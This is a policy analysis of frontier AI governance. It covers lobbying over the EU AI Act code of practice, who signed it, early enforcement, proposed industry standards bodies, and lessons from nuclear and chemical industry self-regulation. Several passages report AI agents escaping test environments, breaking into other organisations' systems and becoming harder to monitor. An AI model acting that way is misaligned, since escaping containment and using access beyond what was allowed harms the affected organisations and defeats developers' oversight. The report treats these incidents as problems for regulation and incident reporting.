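The reporting deadlines are precise, but they run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's server on 1 March and the agent's developer discovers this on 9 March. The first report is due by 14 March, nearly two weeks after the attack. If the developer never notices, no report is due. A stricter standard would also specify how closely a developer must watch its agents during tests.

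### What the lobby papers prove

The clearest evidence of lobbying concerns discrimination and copyright. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states. Both companies asked, in identical words, for the assessment of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be optional. They also objected to the copyright measures. The third draft included much of what they wanted.

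| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that developers must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Copyright in other parties' datasets | Due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
| Uses of the model that infringe copyright | A ban | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

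The companies' influence is the most likely explanation, but the papers don't prove it. Identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated, but it doesn't show why the chairs agreed with them. The chairs may have decided for themselves that the earlier text went beyond the Act, as the companies argued. Or the pressure may have come from the Commission, whose technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had promised in February that the code would not create "any extra burden". The US government was also hostile. Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris in February, and the US mission to the EU sent a letter against the code. The letter became public in late April, so it probably doesn't explain the March draft.

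A fairer test would count failed requests as well as successful ones. Suppose the next draft adopted 20 of 50 requests made only by developers and 5 of 50 made only by campaign groups. Success rates of 40% and 10% would suggest that the developers had more influence, unless they had asked for smaller changes. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes mainly the requests that succeeded. External evaluation stayed in the text, which suggests that the developers could weaken the text but not dictate it.

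Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list. The final code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Someone concerned only with catastrophic risks would therefore have lost little from the developers' best-documented success. But members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen of their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering the law down, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

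### The complaint about access

The two campaign groups also say the procedure favoured the developers. About 350 other organisations had no access to the developers' workshops. According to the groups' sources, the AI Office promised to circulate the minutes but never did. In the large meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, one participant said, the office told them only minor changes were still possible.

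The complaint extends to the consultants who helped the AI Office. They prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can influence the text. One of the firms, Wavestone, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The campaign groups took this to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

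The Commission rejected the charge. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes its spokesperson as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend. The Commission could have made a better case by defending the workshops openly, because the Act lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up a code and gives civil society only a supporting role. The office arguably included more people than it had to. The office had no comparable excuse for failing to share the minutes.

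Unequal access is harder to justify at the end of a drafting process, when the remaining choices are political. In June 2025, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, who works for a think tank, wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that only a few leading US companies could see the latest text. They argue that some people in the EU had come to measure success by whether the companies signed, which let the companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign.

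### Who signed

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI for one chapter. The total is a poor measure of coverage because most of these companies train no models near the frontier. The table shows the developers that matter most for severe risks.

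| Developer | Position on the code |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed all three chapters |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | Not on the list |

Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes. The third draft made some changes, but Meta still refused to sign. Perhaps it would have rejected any code that the Commission could accept, in which case the concessions aimed at it had no chance of winning it over. But they may have helped to persuade other companies, such as Google, which had also cast doubt on its participation but signed.

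The chapters have separate authors, and a company can sign one without the others. This design probably led xAI to sign the safety chapter. With a single document, xAI would have had to accept the copyright rules or reject the safety rules too. A regulator that cares mainly about severe risks should therefore keep the rules on those risks separate from commercial disputes such as the one over copyright.

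### What a signature is worth

The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove their compliance in other ways. Nemitz and Oueslati say that a company outside the code has to show that its own methods are equally effective, which takes considerable work.

Suppose, using invented figures, that following the code costs a developer €10 million. Its own method costs €7 million, but proving that the method is good enough costs another €5 million. The Commission also has a 20% chance of rejecting the proof, in which case the developer has to follow the code after all. Refusing to sign then costs 7 + 5 + 0.2 × 10 = €14 million on average, so signing saves €4 million. The developer will refuse only if signing would cost it more than €4 million elsewhere, for instance because a copyright promise in the code would weaken its position in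 a lawsuit. The regulator can make refusal less attractive by examining alternative methods strictly, without changing the code.

Signing the code doesn't fully protect a company. If the code asks for less than the Act does, a company could follow it in good faith and still break the law. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into one alleged gap of this kind, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. A member of the European Parliament had complained that the Act requires up-to-date information on the energy used to develop a model, while the code allows exemptions. Energy records matter little for safety, but if the complaint is right, signatories will trust the code less on other points too.

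The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the code consistently. It resembles an industry body, except that a regulator runs it and its members have not authorised anyone to speak for them. Meta and the Chinese developers are not members. Members will have a say in how the code's general phrases are interpreted in practice, and those interpretations may also be applied to developers outside the taskforce.

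### The first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to impose fines under these rules, evaluate models and restrict access to them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the questions on 26 August.

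Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the models after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, so the Act has reached developers that the code did not. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can repeat it and then impose a fine.

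When Virkkunen described these questions in November, she said the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Act's preamble allows internal or external testing, and the stricter rule comes from the code. If the Commission holds non-signatories to her reading, Meta could have to follow a central provision of the code it refused to sign. Mätzler sees a similar expectation in the requests that companies have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

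The incidents of summer 2026 tested the reporting rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into other organisations during tests. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. On 6 November the Commission therefore sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

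In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Any case would have to address the Act's exemption for some research activities, because the models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the rules may not cover an agent that escapes before release, one of the dangers the code's drafters most wanted to address.

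Both companies have signed the code, but this has not spared them the Commission's scrutiny. If the Commission investigates only the two companies that disclosed their incidents, other developers may decide to look less closely at their own agents. The AI Office can counter this by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower fine and by checking developers that have reported nothing.

So far the EU depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers say that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The Commission has begun to do so by preparing secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

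### Where the method could work

Independent chairs can replace a common representative only where a law already binds the developers. Without the EU AI Act, Meta could have refused the code without having to explain itself to anyone. The Ditchley Foundation played a similar role in drafting the Dumfries House Principles, but no law backed its talks. In the United States, a state with its own frontier AI law could appoint chairs to specify what that law requires, but a federal agency has no such law to build on.

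The method also takes time. The drafting lasted more than nine months, and another year passed before the Commission could impose fines. About 23 months separated the appointment of the chairs from the first enforcement powers, and developers released several generations of models in that time. This method would be too slow for an urgent rule, such as one on containing agents after an escape. A regulator could instead ask one or two chairs to draft only that rule within a few weeks, then add it to a longer code later. The EU saved some time by starting before the duties applied, and any government that has passed a law not yet in force could do the same.

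Both sides also have to accept the drafters, even if they dislike the result. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers, while campaigners said the developers had better access. Reporters Without Borders withdrew, but most groups stayed and most Western frontier developers signed, which was enough for a European code. Chinese developers might not accept chairs chosen by the Commission alone, so a code meant to cover them would need several governments to appoint the chairs together.

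With little effort, another regulator could avoid much of the dispute over access by publishing minutes of every meeting with developers, with trade secrets removed, and releasing each draft to all participants at the same time. With each new draft, the chairs could list the main requests and explain why they had accepted or rejected them. Outsiders could then compare how often the chairs accepted different participants' requests, instead of inferring influence from leaked papers.

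The regulator should also decide before drafting starts what it will do if an important developer refuses to sign. The Commission can make the code generally valid across the EU by a formal act, and Nemitz and Oueslati point out that it could do so without the companies' signatures. Had it announced in September 2024 that it would use this power if any developer of a systemic-risk model refused to sign, threatening to refuse would have given developers much less leverage.

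## Industry bodies that AI developers have built or planned

Developers can also write common standards through a body of their own. They know their models better than outsiders do, and a private body could change a test in weeks. But the companies that have to follow the standards would also control the body that writes them. Four bodies, one of them still planned, come closest to this arrangement.

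| | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | China's AI Industry Alliance | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Its four founders, plus Amazon and Meta | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; other members undecided | Chinese companies, universities and institutes | Companies and universities that favour open models |
| Who pays and who runs it | Members pay fees and fill the board | Industry would pay most of the cost; the voting rule is undecided | A state research institute provides the secretariat | IBM and Meta started it |
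| What it has produced | Technical reports, a research fund and an agreement to share information | Nothing yet | Safety commitments by 17 companies | Open software and policy papers |
| May it negotiate for members? | No | Undecided | No known mandate | It argues for open models but cannot commit its members |
| Can it discipline them? | No stated power | Undecided | No known power | No known power |

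### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, five days after they made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among these six.

The Frontier Model Forum has the US tax status of a business association, and Chris Meserole is its executive director. In describing its work, the Forum lists biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats as its main concerns. It doesn't mention agents that escape from their developers, which became the most visible danger in 2026.

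In March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about flaws that attackers could exploit, attempts to break into or manipulate their systems, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If Anthropic finds a prompt that gets past its own safeguards and probably OpenAI's too, it can warn OpenAI, which can then fix the flaw before criminals find it. Anthropic can expect the same favour later. The agreement needs no penalty, because a company that stopped sharing would soon stop receiving warnings.

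Sharing is harder when a company's own agent escapes, because the developer that reports it admits a failure that customers and courts may hold against it, and may learn little in return. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had escaped their test environments, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). All four belonged to the Forum when it adopted the agreement, but it is unclear whether they had warned each other. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of such incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the firms that the agents had broken into.

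The Forum has also published technical reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. A regulator can take definitions from them, and a new developer can learn what the leading companies do. But the reports mostly describe what members already do, so it is hard to tell whether the Forum has changed anyone's conduct.

METR found that twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025. The twelve were all six Forum members and six of the other 14 signatories (43%). Membership may explain the difference, but so may wealth and scrutiny, since the members are among the richest and most closely watched of the 20. Anthropic, a member, published its first framework in September 2023, before the Forum had an executive director.

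Deadlines explain the timing better. MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) reports that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, the year of the Seoul deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as US and European legal deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, adds that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. An industry body with real power could require all of these, but the Forum has not done so in three years.

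### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and sets thresholds on them. Any developer with a model above the thresholds counts as a "Frontier Lab".
2. The body encourages each Frontier Lab to publish technical details of its models, keep strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund safety research properly.
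3. Each Frontier Lab voluntarily submits new models for review, up to 30 days before release.
4. Once the review has proved reliable, passing it becomes compulsory.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown if reviewers found a major risk, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). However, competition law may limit this.

The voluntary stage has the same weakness as other voluntary promises. If the review delays a release by 30 days, a developer with a three-month lead over its closest rival loses a third of that lead, while a rival that skips the review loses nothing. The delay would be much shorter if the review ran alongside tests the developer was already doing. A founder could therefore attract more members by accepting a nearly finished model for review than by waiting for the final version, provided that the developer reported any later changes.

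In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said the body should ideally be operating before the end of the year. He called the signals from his talks with the administration "very positive" and said the heads of other major laboratories agreed at a high level. A week later, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported growing support for the plan, which Hassabis modelled on FINRA, the US brokers' body.

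### The Standards Authority without a federal overseer

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the White House's draft order for a public-private regulator lacked enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that Congress was moving slowly before the November elections and that the White House was not pressing for new rules.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nearly all the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, so a negotiator should treat them as provisional.

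Without government backing, the body could not carry out the last stage of Hassabis's plan, because only a government can forbid a company to sell a model that has failed a test. The Authority could withhold a certificate, but a developer could ignore the result unless customers, insurers or governments required the certificate.

According to 李, the Authority would write standards for tests, incident reports and auditors, and would also specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The last task may be its most useful. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised external testing in 2023 without agreeing on what a test should cover. The Authority could specify which versions of a model the testers get, for how long, and what they must publish afterwards, so that companies could no longer keep the same promise in very different ways.

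Common incident reports could also fill a gap in government rules. GovAI notes that California officials thought the July attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but the European rules do not require an independent external investigation. The Authority could require both a report and an investigation for every escape. Its founders would be voting to disclose their own failures, so the threshold they choose will show how serious they are.

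The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The US Commerce Department already has a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex work. They would supplement the centre's tests, though nobody has settled how to divide the work. Fladgate reports that Elon Musk suggested having competing laboratories test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skills and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and to learn how a competitor's model works.

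李 lists people the working group has discussed for its leadership, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Commerce Department's testing unit. The group had not approached everyone on the list.

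The scientific advisers would bring expertise, but also conflicts of interest. Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wants inside each company, so Barnes could be advising a body that certifies her own organisation. Christiano would have ties to a founding member and to the government unit whose work the Authority might share. Advisers could recuse themselves from decisions affected by such ties, but the field is small, and the Authority might run short of experts free to take part.

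The Authority still appears to be a plan in early December 2026. One news aggregator claimed in October that it had launched, but none of the three founders appears to have confirmed this. On 3 December the White House still left each signatory of its accord to set its own minimum standards. The companies must announce a roadmap that month for controls meant to monitor their models' alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes this part of the White House statement.

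All six companies are due to hire an external auditor by 31 December, before the Authority could certify any. A company that signs a long contract may later resist a rule that disqualifies its auditor. It could avoid this by hiring the auditor for one year, or by reserving the right to switch to a certified firm.

### The Chinese alliance and the developers of open models

China's AI Industry Alliance began in 2017 with government backing, and a research institute under the industry ministry provides its secretariat. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed its safety commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and study the risks of advanced AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul pledge, so the alliance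 brought in developers that foreign governments had not.

The Chinese text had no counterpart to the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control. Outsiders also cannot easily check most of the promises. But the Chinese state has its own ways to compel these companies, because providers of public chatbots generally have to register them with the authorities. A foreign negotiator could therefore use the alliance to compare test methods and incident reports, but would also need the government to secure a promise that Chinese developers would have to keep.

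Developers of open models have organisations of their own. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 companies, universities and other organisations. It argues for open research and open models, but most of its members, which include chip makers and universities, could not carry out a promise about frontier models.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a newer group around Nvidia, may be more useful for safety. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the alliance had announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would share intelligence about threats involving AI agents. This resembles part of the Forum's work. A flaw in one widely copied open model might affect thousands of systems, and the alliance and the Forum could exchange warnings without agreeing on whether companies should publish model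 weights.

A body for open models would also have to include Chinese companies. The newsletter in which Kahn reported support for Hassabis's plan also described Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, as having shocked the world. A body run from the United States by Moonshot's competitors has little to offer the company, and neither IBM nor Nvidia can represent it.

### The charge that the leaders write rules for their rivals

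Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a 13 September post quoted by The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a standards body.

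Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, made a similar point. According to Fladgate, he said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

A rule can have this effect even if its authors mean well. If every member had to pay $5 million a year for an audit, that would be 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. A standard on monitoring after release would likewise cost developers of open models far more than it would cost the founders.

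In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them when they get in its way. Karpf also objects to embedded evaluators on practical grounds. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator with the same skills earning a fifth of that (about $80,000) will eventually apply for one. If the company's own backers instead pay the evaluators similar salaries, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. Bank supervisors work inside banks too, but Karpf points out that the law requires them to be there.

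Other critics doubt that a private body will do much. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. 李 cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation without solving the underlying problem. The Forum's record supports this doubt more than it supports Gomez's fear, because a body with so little power over its members is unlikely to have kept anyone out of the market.

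The founders have several replies. Hassabis says that such a body needs substantial money, mostly from industry, to hire world-class staff and pay for the computing that large-scale tests require. Axios notes that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all aim their proposals at the few models powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm, and that none wants a broad crackdown. According to 李, Altman has named monopoly and loss of control among the worst outcomes for AI. The three companies also wanted federal oversight at first, which would have limited their power over the rules.

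The exemption for less capable models addresses the complaint about cost fairly well, since Cohere would owe nothing if its models stayed below the thresholds. But the exemption doesn't address Gomez's question about who writes the rules, because a developer whose model improved enough to cross the thresholds would have to pass tests that its competitors had designed. The loss of federal oversight makes this worse, because under the original plan a small developer could at least have appealed to an agency.

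Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that Hassabis said in October that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". This fits his preference for a body that updates its own tests, since a statute written too early could require the wrong tests for years. But a private body can also choose the wrong test, and its founders could then profit from keeping it.

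Cohere's conduct suggests that smaller developers will accept common standards set by someone else. In November it signed the Paris text alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, promising to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists ten companies as signatories, without Google or Meta. The text may have been easier to accept because France and the other governments that signed are not Cohere's competitors. It is also less burdensome to sign because no one has said how it will be enforced.

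A regulator can test the charge that the founders are trying to protect their position by asking what a proposed standard would require each of them to change. If none of the three would have to change anything, while their rivals face large costs, the founders should have to show that no cheaper measure would be as safe. The charge is much harder to support if the standard also forces Google or OpenAI to delay a release.

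### Choices for a founder

The founders still have time to design the Authority so that outsiders can trust it, and the entry rule comes first because it decides whom the other rules affect. The Forum's twelve-month definition of a frontier model updates automatically, while Hassabis would let the body set and update the thresholds. His approach is more flexible, but it also lets members choose whom to burden. Suppose four developers score 90, 85, 72 and 60 on the chosen benchmarks. A threshold of 70 covers the first three. The members could raise it to 80 to exclude the third developer and escape its criticism, or lower it to 55 to impose the same duties on the fourth, a new competitor.

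An independent panel should set the thresholds and publish its reasons. It should use tests for particular dangers as well as general benchmarks, because a small model trained mainly on biology could score 40 overall and still help someone make a pathogen.

The voting rule determines whether the founders control the body. The table assumes three founders who always vote together, which is the worst case for everyone else.

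| Seats on the board | Votes needed | Can the founders pass a rule alone? | Can they block one alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 founders, 2 other members | 3 of 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 founders, 2 other members, 2 outsiders | 4 of 7 | No | No |
| 3 founders, 2 other members, 2 outsiders | 5 of 7 | No | Yes |
| 3 founders, 3 other members, 3 outsiders | 5 of 9 | No | No |

In the third row, the two-thirds requirement gives the founders a veto. They have no veto in the second and fourth rows, but they could leave if the others outvoted them on something important, so the board will probably still compromise with them. Weighting votes by fees would return control to the largest companies, so it should be used only for the budget.

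Outside directors help only if they don't depend on the members. If the founders appoint and can dismiss them, the seven-seat board may behave like the five-seat one. A government, a university association or a panel of former judges could appoint them for a single fixed term. The Authority could pay them and its auditors from a common fund, and bar them from working for a member for two years afterwards. This would weaken the temptation to please a future employer, but it would not remove the salary gap that Karpf describes.

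Publishing takes little effort and would greatly help a body without legal power. The Authority should publish its votes, the tests it uses and each member's result on the same scale. Where details would help an attacker, it can publish the verdict and give the evidence only to governments. It should also publish proposed standards before a vote, so that a company like Cohere can object while the text can still change.

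Expulsion is the hardest power to use. In the earlier example with five developers, the threat works only if membership is worth more than the 2.5 each developer would gain by leaving, for instance because insurers charge members less or governments buy only certified models. Without such benefits, an expelled developer saves the cost of compliance and keeps selling.

Expulsion also removes the developer that most needs watching. It would be better to give the member a private deadline to fix the problem, then issue a public notice, then withdraw its voting rights and certificate, while still requiring it to report incidents. The founders should agree before launch that the Authority will send its evidence to regulators if it expels a member. They should also decide who votes on a case against one of the three founders, because the other two could otherwise protect it.

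## What industry safety bodies achieved in other industries

Older industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, stockbroking and made-to-order DNA, have already tried peer inspections, common codes and expulsion. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that associations began to police their members only in industries that people distrusted or considered unsafe. In such an industry, a company can lose customers or face new laws because of a rival's accident, so it has a reason to care how the rival behaves.

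### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but every company that ran a reactor faced public anger and new rules. These companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Rees gives the standard account of what followed in *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the risk the operators shared, since another accident at any plant could ruin all of them.

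About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for two weeks. Some are INPO staff, and others are engineers and operators on loan from other companies. They watch the crews at work, compare what they see with INPO's standards, and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The team reports to the company's chief executive in person. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but at a yearly meeting it shows the chief executives how all the plants compare. An executive with a badly rated plant then faces colleagues who know that an accident there could close their own plants.

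Besides embarrassment, INPO can also put pressure on its members through their insurer and their federal regulator. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, sells policies only to INPO members. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that INPO's inspections influence the premiums NEIL charges. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. In a case Trout describes, an operator's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs because of information that INPO passed to the NRC.

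### How much credit INPO deserves

In 1980, a typical US nuclear reactor shut itself down in an emergency about seven times a year. By the late 1990s, it did so less than once a year. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, partly because they broke down less often.

No US commercial reactor core has melted since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. American reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years before the accident and have run for about 4,500 since. If the risk per reactor-year had stayed constant, a single accident would have had about a one in eleven chance of happening in the earlier period. The drop in emergency shutdowns is better evidence because it is based on thousands of events.

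INPO shares the credit for safer US nuclear plants with regulators and new owners. After 1979 the NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans, and from the late 1990s stronger companies bought badly run plants. Nobody can properly separate the effects of these changes from INPO's, because every operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same difficulty for concentrated industries in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit, since it tracked emergency shutdowns and pressed members to reduce them.

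INPO's inspections also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a lining about a centimetre thick. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. The NRC has been a less reliable backstop than INPO's admirers suggest. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had still not made. INPO and the NRC also work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States accounts for its nuclear safety to other countries. A regulator that relies on an industry body for information may find it awkward to criticise that body.

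### Chemical makers that graded themselves

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

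Responsible Care's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. Each company promised "ongoing reduction" of waste and chose its own target, so it could comply by using less office paper. Each company also graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for failing to meet them.

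King and Lenox evaluated the programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They could compare members with non-members because US plants have to report their releases of toxic chemicals.

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.
2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted was dirtier than its peers.
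3. They compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year.

Larger, better-known and dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that test depends on companies that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990 than before, but non-members accounted for the acceleration. They may have worked harder because critics turned their attention to them.

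Dirty companies may have joined because they most needed to protect their reputations, and they might have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Part of their solution uses companies with several plants. For example, if local pressure on Dow's plant in New Jersey persuades Dow to join, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. They could estimate the effect of membership itself by following such plants.

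They found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equalled about three and a half years of average reductions. The exact figure is uncertain. In their earlier working paper, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution relative to plant size, members did no better on average and 7 to 9% worse in some tests. None of these studies found that the programme reduced pollution.

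The programme may have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. One explanation is that managers wanted to learn how other companies prevented explosions because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

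### What outside auditors added

From 2005 the association made its members hire outside certifiers, as many critics had asked. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists third-party checks among the features of effective programmes, along with outside coercion and a forum for changing the rules. He also says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care fulfil its promise.

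Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that third-party certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit.

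The certifiers mainly check whether a company has a management system and follows it, and a company can do both while emitting as much as before. Under the White House accord on AI, a company could likewise set itself easy goals and pass its audit without making its models any safer.

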